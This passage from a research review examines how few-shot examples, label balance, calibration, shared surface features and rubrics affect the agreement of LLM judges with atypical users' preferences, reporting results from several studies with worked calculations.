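| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 0.34 |
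| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.21 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 0.35 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 0.21 |

(The kappas follow from the other columns.)

With three Yes labels, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. With one Yes label, it stayed within 1.5 points of theirs. The judge's errors also shifted toward accepting answers that people rejected. With three Yes labels, it accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that people rejected, about three quarters.

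The problem with the lopsided set is clear from the judge's acceptance rate but not from its raw agreement with people. On NExT-QA, the judge agreed with people on 63.5% of the answers when given three Yes labels, which is between the 59% and 65.5% it reached with the two balanced sets.

### Why the effect might go one way

Ahmad and colleagues think that two biases combine. The judge already tends to answer Yes, and a majority of Yes labels strengthens that tendency. A majority of No labels works against it, but three in four is not enough to overcome it.

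The judge's margin, m, is the score it gives to Yes minus the score it gives to No, and it accepts an outcome when m is above zero. If three Yes labels add a constant b to every margin, they turn a No into a Yes wherever m was between −b and 0. If three No labels subtract b, they turn a Yes into a No wherever m was between 0 and b. For only the Yes labels to change the judge's answers, many margins must have been just below zero and few just above it.

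Ahmad and colleagues did not record the margins, so their explanation remains a guess. It also fits the table poorly, because they write that the judge's acceptance rate is normally slightly above the human rate, but it is slightly below in three of the four balanced rows. The human rate is also uncertain, because the model used to settle disagreements sided with the more lenient annotator. On NExT-QA there were 30 disagreements, so a stricter tiebreaker could have lowered the human rate by up to 15 points. The judge given balanced examples would then look lenient, as the explanation requires.

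The experiment has other limits. It used only one set of examples for each skew, and the sets differ in more than their labels. The set with three Yes labels had one question about causes, two about timing and one asking for a description, while the others had two about causes, one about timing and one asking for a description. Ahmad and colleagues reply that acceptance varied by only about 9 points between question types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30. They also cite a test with one example, in which average acceptance was higher with Yes examples than with No examples, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. But each average covers only two examples, and on NExT-QA one of the Yes examples gave slightly lower acceptance than one of the No examples.

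The content of the examples could matter in a way that neither reply addresses. A Yes label on a loosely matching answer teaches the judge a lenient standard, while a Yes label on an exact match does not. The set with three Yes labels could therefore have raised acceptance because a few of those labels were generous, whatever the balance of labels. Testing several sets at each balance would separate the effect of the content from the effect of the balance.

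It is also unclear how the effect changes between these points. BiasICL found an almost steady rise. Ahmad and colleagues found a jump at three Yes labels and no upward trend below it. Kwon and colleagues saw little harm from example sets with only one label, but their prompt named the style that the judge had to recognise. Checking an answer against a reference is closer to their task than to judging a matter of taste, because the prompt contains the correct standard. A judge that has to infer the standard from the examples might depend on their labels even more.

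### Balancing the labels

Ahmad and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of Yes and No examples, partly because people who write examples tend to pick good cases, which makes most of the labels Yes. In their experiment, balanced sets kept the judge's acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the people's rate. But a judge can match that rate while accepting different outcomes, and one balanced set produced the lowest kappa in the table, 0.17.

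Balancing approved and rejected examples can mislead the judge when a user rejects nearly everything. The labels show both where the user draws the line between approval and rejection and how often the user approves. A balanced set preserves the line but makes it look as if the user approves half of all outcomes.

Suppose a user approves 5% of the jokes an agent writes, and a new joke has features that are four times as common among jokes the user approves as among those they reject. At the true approval rate, the odds of approval are 4 × 5/95, or 0.21, a probability of 17%. A judge that treats the 50% approval rate in a balanced set of examples as the user's actual rate starts from even odds and estimates an 80% probability, so it approves a joke the user would probably reject.

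These errors matter more when the user approves of very little. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 jokes are good, and a judge gets 90% of both the good and the bad ones right. It will approve 45 good jokes and 95 bad ones. About two thirds of the jokes it approves are bad, so its approvals would be a poor signal for training an agent.

How much the judge loses without the approval rate depends on how clear the user's rule is. If the user insists on 60% of the sum, an offer either meets that or doesn't, so a judge that has inferred the rule doesn't need the rate. When the user is rating jokes, many cases remain uncertain even with good examples, and the rate should settle some of them.

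Balancing the set also takes work. At an approval rate of 5%, finding four approved outcomes takes 80 labels on average, and a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. Leaving out rejections that the judge would have got right anyway takes less work and also makes the set less lopsided. If a user really does reject everything, there are no approved outcomes to add, and inventing one would give the judge a wrong example.

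The prompt could instead state the rate in words, for example that the user approves about one joke in twenty. This might not correct the impression from balanced examples, since Gupta and colleagues found that examples influenced models more than an explicit statement of a coin's bias did. Another option is to keep the natural mix, in which nineteen in twenty of this user's labels would be No. A majority of No labels did no visible harm in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, but they only tested proportions up to three in four.

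Lopsided examples need not prevent a system from telling good outcomes from bad. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes a test in which the task was to decide whether a step in a piece of reasoning was correct. The histories had 128 to 1,024 labelled steps, of which 66% to 95% were correct. The test used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct steps accepted + share of incorrect steps rejected)

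A judge that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however common that answer is. The study's method, which uses a separate predictor for the decision, reached 92.62% with one version of Qwen3.5. Balanced accuracy would also suit the user who rejects 95% of jokes, since a judge that always answers No would reach 95% raw agreement with that user.

### Averaging over orders and draws

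Another remedy is to run the judge several times with the examples in different orders and take the majority verdict. If each label comes last in proportion to its frequency among the examples, recency bias largely cancels out. Majority-label bias remains, because every order contains the same labels. Using five orders also takes five times as many judge calls as using one.

Li and colleagues instead searched for the best order by testing up to 128 orders on a separate set of labelled questions. For classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders reached 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the results kept improving until the set had about 250 labelled questions, many more than most users will provide. A good order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another, so users can't reuse somebody else's order.

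Changing which examples are used can also affect the results. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets of one example each and ran the whole system with each set, from the video input to the judge's verdict. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted between 53.1% and 71.2% of the answers depending on the example, a spread of 18 points. On MSVD-QA, the spread was 14 points. The video model also read the example and adapted the format of its answers, so the judge accounts for only part of the variation.

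A single draw can therefore be misleading. The first example that Ahmad and colleagues drew raised the NExT-QA acceptance rate by 16.1 points over a prompt without examples. The average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8 and so a standard error of 3.0 (6.8/√5). The gain could be due to chance (p = 0.126).

With four examples per prompt, the spread on NExT-QA was 28.6 points, or only 4.2 without the set that had three Yes labels. Adding examples seems to average out their individual quirks, but it doesn't protect against an unbalanced mix of labels.

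Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws of examples. Four draws of four examples each, with no overlap, require 16 labelled examples. A user with only eight can still reorder them or leave a few out each time, although the resulting prompts will share many quirks.

Varying the whole prompt may help too. Omar and colleagues took a majority vote across three prompts: one without examples, one with five examples and one that asked the judge to reason step by step. The majority vote passed their test in 41.3% of cases, compared with 35.3% to 37.3% for the separate prompts. Split votes can also be used to find outcomes that the user could label and add to the examples.

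### Calibration

Calibration corrects the judge's probabilities without changing the examples. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the researcher replaces the outcome in the prompt with a content-free string, such as "N/A", and records the probability the model assigns to each label. An unbiased judge should assign Yes and No equal probability. Any difference measures the combined bias from the examples and the model. To correct for it, the researcher divides the judge's probabilities for real outcomes by the recorded ones.

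Suppose the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.7 for the empty outcome and 0.6 for a real one. The correction has two steps:

- Divide each probability by its value for the empty outcome. Yes becomes 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857, and No becomes 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333.
- Rescale the results to add up to 1. Yes becomes 0.857 / (0.857 + 1.333) = 0.39.

The verdict changes from Yes to No. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the cut-off for Yes from 0.5 to 0.7. The judge gave Yes a lower probability for the real outcome than for an empty one, so the correction treats the real outcome as evidence for No.

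Ahmad and colleagues expect calibration to work well on the bias they found, but they did not test it. They cite later work showing that this kind of correction doesn't remove every label bias. Calibration also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

The choice of empty outcome can also affect the measurement. The judge might treat "The agent accepted N/A dollars" as a failed negotiation and answer No for that reason. *Surprise Calibration* notes that Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement three times for a given set of examples. This adds little computation if the examples never change, but a system that retrieves new examples for each outcome needs new measurements for every verdict.

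For the user who rejects 95% of jokes, calibration has the same drawback as balancing. Suppose the examples reflect the user's true rate, and the judge has learned from them to give an empty outcome a 5% chance of approval. If it gives a real joke a 10% chance, dividing by the empty outcome's probabilities and rescaling raises that to 68%, and the judge approves a joke it had correctly rated as unlikely to be approved. The method assumes that Yes and No should be equally likely before the judge sees the outcome, which is false for this user. Testing the judge on an empty outcome can't distinguish a bias toward No from a preference it correctly learned.

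The user's own labels can show whether the user really prefers No. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* describes a correction fitted to people's labels rather than to empty outcomes. It improved agreement with people by an average of 111.74% over the uncorrected judges, which already had examples in their prompts. A simpler method would be to set aside some labelled outcomes and choose the cut-off that gives the best verdicts on them. This would keep a preference for No if the user really has one. But the labels set aside must include some approvals, and 40 labels from this user would contain about two.

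## Experiments on surface features the examples happen to share

A judge can learn the wrong rule even when it has enough examples, in a sensible order and with balanced labels. This can happen because the outcomes a user prefers often share features other than the ones that made the user prefer them.

Suppose a user asks three cooking questions, gets two answers to each, and always picks the blunt answer over the polite one. The user cares only about bluntness, but the blunt answer is also shorter each time. At least four rules fit these choices. The table shows which answer each rule picks from a new pair, assuming the judge prefers politeness by default.

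| Rule | New pair about cooking | New pair about travel |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers blunt answers | long and blunt | long and blunt |
| Prefers short answers | short and polite | short and polite |
| Prefers blunt answers, but only about cooking | long and blunt | short and polite (default) |
| Prefers short answers, but only about cooking | short and polite | short and polite (default) |

When a user's chosen examples are all short, blunt answers about cooking, the user may prefer blunt answers in general, short answers, or blunt answers only about cooking. One more example can separate these rules. If the user picks a long, blunt answer about travel over a short, polite one, only the general preference for bluntness still fits. The same choice on a cooking question would rule out a preference for short answers but leave open whether the preference for bluntness extends beyond cooking. Another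 short, blunt cooking answer would not rule out any of the three.

Examples often share a surface feature by chance. In the comparisons behind *JudgeSense* (2026), a test set for judges, people preferred the longer answer about 70% of the time. If a user prefers longer answers at that rate, independently for each pair, then three random examples will all favor the longer answer 34% of the time, and five will 17% of the time.

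### Which feature the model picks

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. In the test items, the two features predicted different labels, as in a positive restaurant review. Half the examples were labelled 1 and half 0, so balancing the labels, as Ahmad and colleagues recommend, does not remove this problem.

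On reviews, text-davinci-002 went by sentiment rather than subject 92% of the time, and by sentiment rather than length, capital letters or the final punctuation mark about 98% to 99% of the time. It showed no clear preference between whether a comment was toxic and some other feature, such as the group it mentioned.

Si and colleagues then tried to make the model use the other feature, which they now treated as the intended one. They tested four changes separately: replacing half the examples with ones whose labels only the intended feature explained, using meaningful label words such as "short" and "long", adding an instruction, and adding an explanation to each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 labelled reviews by the intended feature. A rate of 50% means it favoured neither feature.

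| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples | Half replaced | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

The result in the punctuation row is the most worrying for atypical users. Eight of the sixteen examples had labels that contradicted their sentiment, yet the model followed sentiment 98% of the time. The same model could follow flipped labels in Wei and colleagues' experiment, although it had more examples there. A model may find it easier to reverse a familiar feature than to notice an unfamiliar one.

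Explanations worked much better for punctuation, but they named the feature outright, as in "The review ends with an exclamation mark". Like the explanations in Kwon and colleagues' ultimatum game, they partly described the rule.

### Shortcuts planted in the examples

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a meaningless cue, either a word or a neutral sentence such as "This is a shortcut", to otherwise clear examples with one label. They then added the same cue to test items with the opposite label, so a model that relied on the cue would get them wrong.

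With four examples in the prompt, the planted sentence lowered the accuracy of the model OPT-13B from 96% to 62% on one set of film reviews. When the cue was in the examples but not in the test items, the accuracy of the OPT models changed by less than 5 points, so the examples were still useful and the cue itself had misled the models. Shakespearean or biblical style also worked as a cue, and a shared style is closer to what might happen with a real user's examples. In prompts with eight examples, planting the cue in one lowered accuracy more than planting it in four.

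Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On product reviews, the planted sentence lowered OPT-13B's score by about 35 points and the much smaller OPT-1.3B's by about 50.

These results are compatible with those of Si and colleagues. At 62% accuracy, OPT-13B still followed sentiment more often than the cue. Models usually judge by familiar meaning, but a surface feature shared by the examples can change many verdicts.

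Length is a more realistic cue than a planted sentence. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) used short texts as examples of one label and long texts as examples of the other. Accuracy then fell on test items that broke this pattern. An average difference of a few tokens (word fragments) was enough to cause the bias, and adding examples could make it worse. Tang and colleagues had found that their cue generally did less damage with more examples, so the effect of adding examples seems to depend on the task or the cue.

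### Ambiguous examples in newer models

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous examples from identifying ones. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" are ambiguous because they fit both a list of capitals and a list of largest cities. "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" are identifying because they fit only the list of largest cities. The researchers built a pool of each kind for two tasks, naming a country's sport and naming a person associated with a company. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3 models.

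| Task and model size | Ambiguous: two examples → eight | Identifying: two examples → eight |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, 235 billion | 26.5% → 20.2% | 42.1% → 60.2% |
| Sport, 30 billion | 12.2% → 16.4% | 17.6% → 55.9% |
| Person, 235 billion | 71.3% → 64.8% | 94.0% → 84.5% |
| Person, 30 billion | 73.5% → 82.0% | 90.8% → 99.0% |

Two identifying examples did better than eight ambiguous ones in every row, though only slightly for the smaller model on sport. Each pool had only ten examples, so the pools may have differed in other ways.

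Tong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error for a new prompt. It is the largest error on prompts from training multiplied by a factor on the order of

κ^(L²)

Here κ, which is above 1, measures how far the new prompt is from those in training, and L measures how sharply the error can change as the prompt changes. Ambiguous examples make L larger because replacing one of them can switch the model to a different task. Since L is squared in the exponent, the limit on the error rises quickly as L grows, though the actual error may be much smaller.

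Examples can also introduce shortcuts into reasoning tasks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) found that examples could help on a test of causal reasoning but often added misleading correlations on a test of logic. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning seemed to help more. In one comparison, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 80.25%.

### Surface preferences that judges already have

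Judges have their own preferences about surface features, which the user's examples may reinforce or contradict. Three of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) favoured longer answers, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. In *REPA* (2025), a study of judges for Russian text, the judge with the strongest length bias, GigaChat Lite, favoured longer answers both with and without examples in its prompt.

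Format and style also affect judges. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges' tendency to favour answers from models related to them. Rewriting the answers to remove their style and format reduced a Gemini 2.0 judge's favouritism more than rewriting them to remove particular wording did.

None of these judging studies deliberately adds a surface feature to one user's examples and then tests whether the judge adopts it. The direct evidence for this effect comes from classification and question answering, so its size in a current judge is unknown.

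### Stored preferences that don't apply

Chatbots that remember their users have a related problem, since a stored preference may be irrelevant to the current request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, gave models a request and a stored preference and asked them whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it dominate the answer. The prompt told the models to check whether the preference applied. When the correct choice was to ignore it, people were right 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5 7B 6%. With three to eight irrelevant preferences, people correctly dismissed all of them 75% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

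Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 did do worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model scored lowest when there was only one preference.

Feng and colleagues also looked at the probabilities of individual words. When a user asked for a present for a cat, an irrelevant stored preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, which steered the answer towards a party. They attribute this to models' general tendency to reuse words and styles from the prompt.

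This effect on word choice only partly carries over to judging. A judge that replies only "First" or "Second" doesn't write "lively", so a higher probability for that word can't directly change the verdict. A judge that writes a rationale first is more susceptible to the effect. If the examples are all about recipes, it might discuss practicality in the kitchen and then choose the answer that fits its rationale.

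The models that failed to ignore irrelevant preferences were doing a task closer to a judge's, because they had to classify a preference rather than write an answer. Their failure may help explain why a single retrieved example seemed to lower accuracy on Chatbot Arena in *EpiPersona*. But Feng and colleagues used stated preferences, whereas a judge that sees labelled examples must first infer the preference.

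A warning alone may make the model less accurate. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, a reminder to check relevance lowered the share of fully correct cases from 48.2% to 12.6%. Feng and colleagues' method reached 73.4%. For each possible intention, the model predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with what the user wrote. A judge could use this method when its prompt includes the user's question, but not when the prompt contains only an outcome such as "the agent accepted 50 dollars".

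### Why atypical users are more exposed

A surface feature does the most harm when it seems more plausible to the model than the user's real reason. Many people ask for short answers, and few ask for blunt ones. Suppose the judge starts with a 94% probability that the user prefers politeness, 5% that they prefer short answers and 1% that they prefer blunt ones. With 10% of labels assumed wrong, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities:

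| Pairs in the prompt | Polite | Short | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Three where the user picks short and blunt | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Six of the same kind | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| The first three, plus one where the user picks long and blunt over short and polite | 1% | 35% | 64% |
| The first three, plus two of that kind | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The first three pairs are all diagnostic, and they move the judge off its default, but to the wrong rule. Adding more pairs of the same kind can't fix this, because the right and wrong rules predict the same labels for them, so the ratio between the two rules stays at five to one.

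A shared surface feature is usually less likely to mislead the judge when the user has ordinary tastes. If the user picks polite answers that also happen to be long, the judge is already likely to attribute those choices to politeness, so length has less influence. Si and colleagues' results show the same pattern, because the model's strong tendency to rely on sentiment would help a user who cares about sentiment and harm one who cares about length.

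Preferences for short answers can be hard to learn as well. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models to predict people's choices between answers. The models quickly learned the pairs in which people chose the longer answer, but learned those in which people chose the shorter one only gradually. Their predictions also followed style more closely than people's choices did. A prompted judge may differ, but it might not always easily infer from examples that a user wants short answers.

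### Contrasting pairs and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to use a pair of answers that differ in only one feature. For example, the user or another model rewrites a blunt answer politely, keeping the same facts and about the same length, and the user then labels the pair. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses similar rewrites to test judges. GPT-4o changes one feature of an answer, such as by lengthening it or adding a fake citation, and a change in the judge's verdict reveals a bias.

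Rewriting an answer to change one feature can unintentionally change others. Polite phrasing takes more words, for example, so the lengths need checking. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which also alters one irrelevant feature at a time, excludes pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. That limit is probably too loose when length is the main alternative explanation.

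A pair in which the features conflict separates two known rules faster than a matched pair. Suppose the user chooses the blunt answer, which the bluntness rule predicts with a probability of 90%. If the two answers are equally long, the length rule gives that choice a probability of 50%, so the choice multiplies the odds of bluntness against length by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the blunt answer is longer, the length rule gives that choice a probability of 10%, and the factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. One conflicting pair therefore provides nearly as much evidence as four matched pairs. But matched pairs also provide evidence against rival features that nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to use both.

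Varying the topics would show that the preference isn't limited to cooking, but not whether the user prefers blunt answers or just short ones, since blunt answers tend to be shorter on any topic.

The punctuation results suggest that a user's explanation can show which feature of an example matters when examples alone may not. For instance, "I chose this because it was blunt, and I don't mind the length" rules out the main alternative, that the user chose the example for its length, if the stated reason is the real one.

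A judge's rationale is a poor check on whether a surface feature influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached dates to answers and found that GPT-4o's verdicts on one dataset shifted by 16% towards answers marked 2025 over those marked 1950, but the rationales never mentioned the dates.

A better check is a test set in which the suspected features favor different answers. As with default verdicts, agreement on pairs where they favor the same answer is little evidence of which one the judge follows. *JudgeSense* makes the preferred answer the longer one in exactly half of its pairs. On the final set, always picking the longer answer scores 50.8%, excluding ties.

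Balancing a test set on one feature can unbalance it on another. In an earlier version of that test set, the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer differed in difficulty from those in which they preferred the shorter one. People had been unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at pairs people disagreed on could have looked biased about length.

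Small test sets can also produce patterns by chance. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures how features such as length and position relate to models' choices. It compares its results with those from random preference orders, which show how strong a pattern can look when the feature has no influence.

A user with little time can start with five pairs in which the preferred answer is both blunt and longer. A judge that favors shorter answers should get nearly all of them wrong, while one that guesses at random has a 3% chance of getting all five right.

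## Direct comparisons of examples with descriptions and rubrics

To keep a judge from learning the wrong feature from examples, the user has to rewrite answers, label more pairs or add a reason to each pair. A user who already knows that they like blunt answers could instead write one sentence saying so. To see which works better, a researcher has to give the same models the same preference both as examples and as a description.

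### A value stated or shown

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) made this comparison with ethical dilemmas in *Right vs. Right*. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. She can urge him to confess, which puts truth before loyalty, or keep his secret, which puts loyalty first. Other dilemmas set the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, or justice against mercy. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote all 1,730 dilemmas, each with one action for each of the two competing values.

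Twenty models from six families first chose an action in each dilemma without guidance, which showed their defaults. The researchers then asked for the opposite preference, using either a one-sentence statement, such as that loyalty is more important than truth, or examples. The examples were one, five or ten other dilemmas, each followed by the action that fitted the preferred value, with an instruction to follow the same principle. The score is the share of dilemmas in which a model switched from its default action, so it covers only cases where the preference contradicts the default.

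| Model | Statement | One example | Five examples → ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.4% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% at best |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 41.4% → 42.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76.0% | – | 39.2% → 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 39.3% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | – | – | 28.3% → 18.7% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | – | – | 12.5% → 17.4% |

(The paper gives the missing figures only as bars in a chart.)

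For the four models with figures for both forms, examples had at most slightly more than half the effect of the statement. A single example had very little effect. It changed 11.7% of Llama 3 70B's choices, but just swapping the order of the two actions changed 8.3%. Five examples worked far better than one, and ten worked about as well as five for most models, so Yuan and colleagues suggest using about five or more.

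According to the paper, the chosen action in the examples is either always the first or always the second. The printed prompt gives only the scenario and the text of the chosen action, so a model could not score well by copying a letter from the examples. It could have done so if each example had shown both options and the letter of the chosen one.

A preference for one letter could still distort the score, because the first option in each test dilemma serves the first value of the pair, and the score appears to pool both directions. Going by the average defaults, a model that always answered "Action A" would seem to abandon its choice in nearly 60% of dilemmas, and one that always answered "Action B" in just over 40%, which is about what the best models scored with examples. The larger models rarely changed their answer when the two actions swapped places, so this probably didn't happen,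 but separate figures for each direction would have shown whether it did.

The comparison also favours the statement. The two models that wrote the dilemmas built each one around two named values, and the statement uses the same names, so it is about as good as a description can be. The examples leave out the rejected action. "She decides to keep the secret" could show loyalty, a dislike of conflict, or concern for her brother's marriage. Labelled pairs would have shown what she gave up and might have worked better.

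Mistral 7B's first place is doubtful because it gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the original questions. Any model that changes its answers easily will score well here, whether or not it has interpreted the preference correctly.

How often a model chose a value by default poorly predicted how hard that default was to override. Models preferred truth to loyalty 93% of the time, yet they followed statements about that pair almost perfectly. They preferred the community to the individual only 72% of the time, but followed statements about that pair in only about 60% of cases. Some of that resistance may come from dilemmas that don't clearly set the two values against each other. In the paper's sample for this pair, a conservationist has to decide whether to report illegal logging that a local community depends on. Reporting it protects a habitat, which doesn't clearly put an individual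 first.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they recommended actions rather than judging outcomes for somebody else. But choosing the better of two options is close to what a pairwise judge does, and the gap between the two forms is large.

### Examples inside a rubric

A rubric can contain examples, so a user doesn't have to choose between them. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B used on two tasks, scoring school essays and rating how well a reply follows instructions. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's τ, which compares how the judge and the people order each pair of items. τ is 1 if they order every pair the same way, around 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if their orders are opposite.

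| Task and change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay: from 10–18 examples to three | 0.437 → 0.387 | 0.576 → 0.571 |
| Essay about a source, general rubric: same change | 0.695 → 0.687 | 0.700 → 0.699 |
| Essay about a source, task-specific rubric: same change | 0.629 → 0.644 | 0.666 → 0.680 |
| Following instructions: from no examples to three | 0.536 → 0.585 | 0.470 → 0.578 |
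| Word choice in the argumentative essay: three examples and context added | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |

The fourth row best isolates the effect of adding examples to a rubric. Both judges improved, but with only 250 replies the gains were not statistically significant.

Cutting the number of examples significantly lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the first two essays and raised it on the third. The original examples included explanations of their scores only for the first two essays. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have mattered more than the scores, which would fit Kwon and colleagues' results with the ultimatum game. But the third rubric was also the only one written for a specific essay task, so the type of rubric could have caused the difference instead.

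The last row comes from a different kind of rubric, which scores each quality of the essay separately. With GPT-4o, adding three examples and some context significantly raised agreement on all 13 qualities tested. With Llama, it significantly raised agreement on two and significantly lowered it on three. According to the study's abstract, examples and context increase agreement, but the researchers added them together, so the effect of context alone is unknown. On the instruction task, where the examples came from other instructions with different questions to answer, adding both made no clear difference to the separate scores.

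Splitting a rubric into many criteria had a larger effect and sometimes lowered agreement. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 when it gave one overall score and 0.464 when it answered a list of yes/no questions in separate calls. Agreement fell to 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call, where it heavily favoured yes. Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement, but that conclusion is less secure because it rests partly on comparing three essay tasks that differ in other ways.

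*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put much shorter examples inside the criteria. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, and a judge checked long reports against them. The researchers compared the bare criteria with versions that listed a few instances in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. They scored the judge against people's verdicts using macro F1. For each possible verdict, this measure combines two rates, how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict and how often it gives that verdict when people do. It then averages the results over the verdicts.

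With yes/no verdicts, the bracketed instances raised macro F1 by 0.012 to 0.028, depending on which system had written the reports. When the judge could also answer "partially satisfied", the gain was 0.025 to 0.036. These improvements are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The bracketed instances explain what a criterion means, so they would suit a user whose description contains a vague word. Unlike labelled examples, they don't show a past outcome with somebody's verdict on it.

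When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples of its own, macro F1 for yes/no verdicts fell by about 0.2. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge and the people it was compared with were applying slightly different criteria.

The source of the examples also mattered in a newer experiment. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave rubrics to five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and identified the clauses they disagreed on most. Opus 5.5 rewrote those clauses, and about half of the rewritten clauses also received example pairs, each with one item that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, but their agreement with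 human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Examples labelled by judges can only show the judges' own standard. Song and colleagues' maths judge likewise became more consistent when it read its own earlier scores. An atypical user has to supply the labels and any rewording of the rubric.

### What an official answer contributes

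An exam rubric often includes an official answer as well as criteria. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats a reference answer as a separate aid from a rubric or labelled examples, and one experiment suggests that the reference answer can matter more than the criteria.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to Taiwanese national exams. For twelve of the questions, Lin first removed the criteria, then the official answer as well. Lin measured the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from which judge graded them.

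| Judge receives | ICC |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, the judges agreed less and gave higher marks, by 0.074 of the full mark on average. They still separated good answers from bad ones on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but on questions that they could only check against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third.

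An atypical preference is more like the second kind of question, because a judge can't work it out from general knowledge. An official answer is also like a labelled example, since it is an outcome with the implied verdict "full marks". So a single ideal outcome might replace much of a rubric for a user as well.

That is a stretch, though, because exam questions have a narrow range of correct answers and tastes usually don't. One perfect joke says little about which other jokes the user would like. The exam essays, which come closest to a matter of taste, all received nearly the same marks under every condition, including one with a rubric of 26 levels. Lin can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. No person marked any of the answers, so the ICC measures agreement among judges. (The judges did pass a basic check in the main experiment, giving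 empty answer sheets zero and official answers 99% of full marks on average.)

### Turning examples into a description

A user with plenty of past choices and no description can ask a model to write one. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this as a compression problem. Given a set of labelled pairs, it looks for a short list of principles, called a constitution, from which a language model can reproduce the labels:

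best constitution = the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises agreement(c)

Here agreement(c) is the percentage of pairs on which a model that follows c picks the same answer as the original label. The method searches for c in five steps:

1. A language model reads the pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices.
2. A second model groups similar principles together.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
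4. It tests the remaining principles against the labels.
5. It discards those that do badly in the test, and the rest form the constitution.

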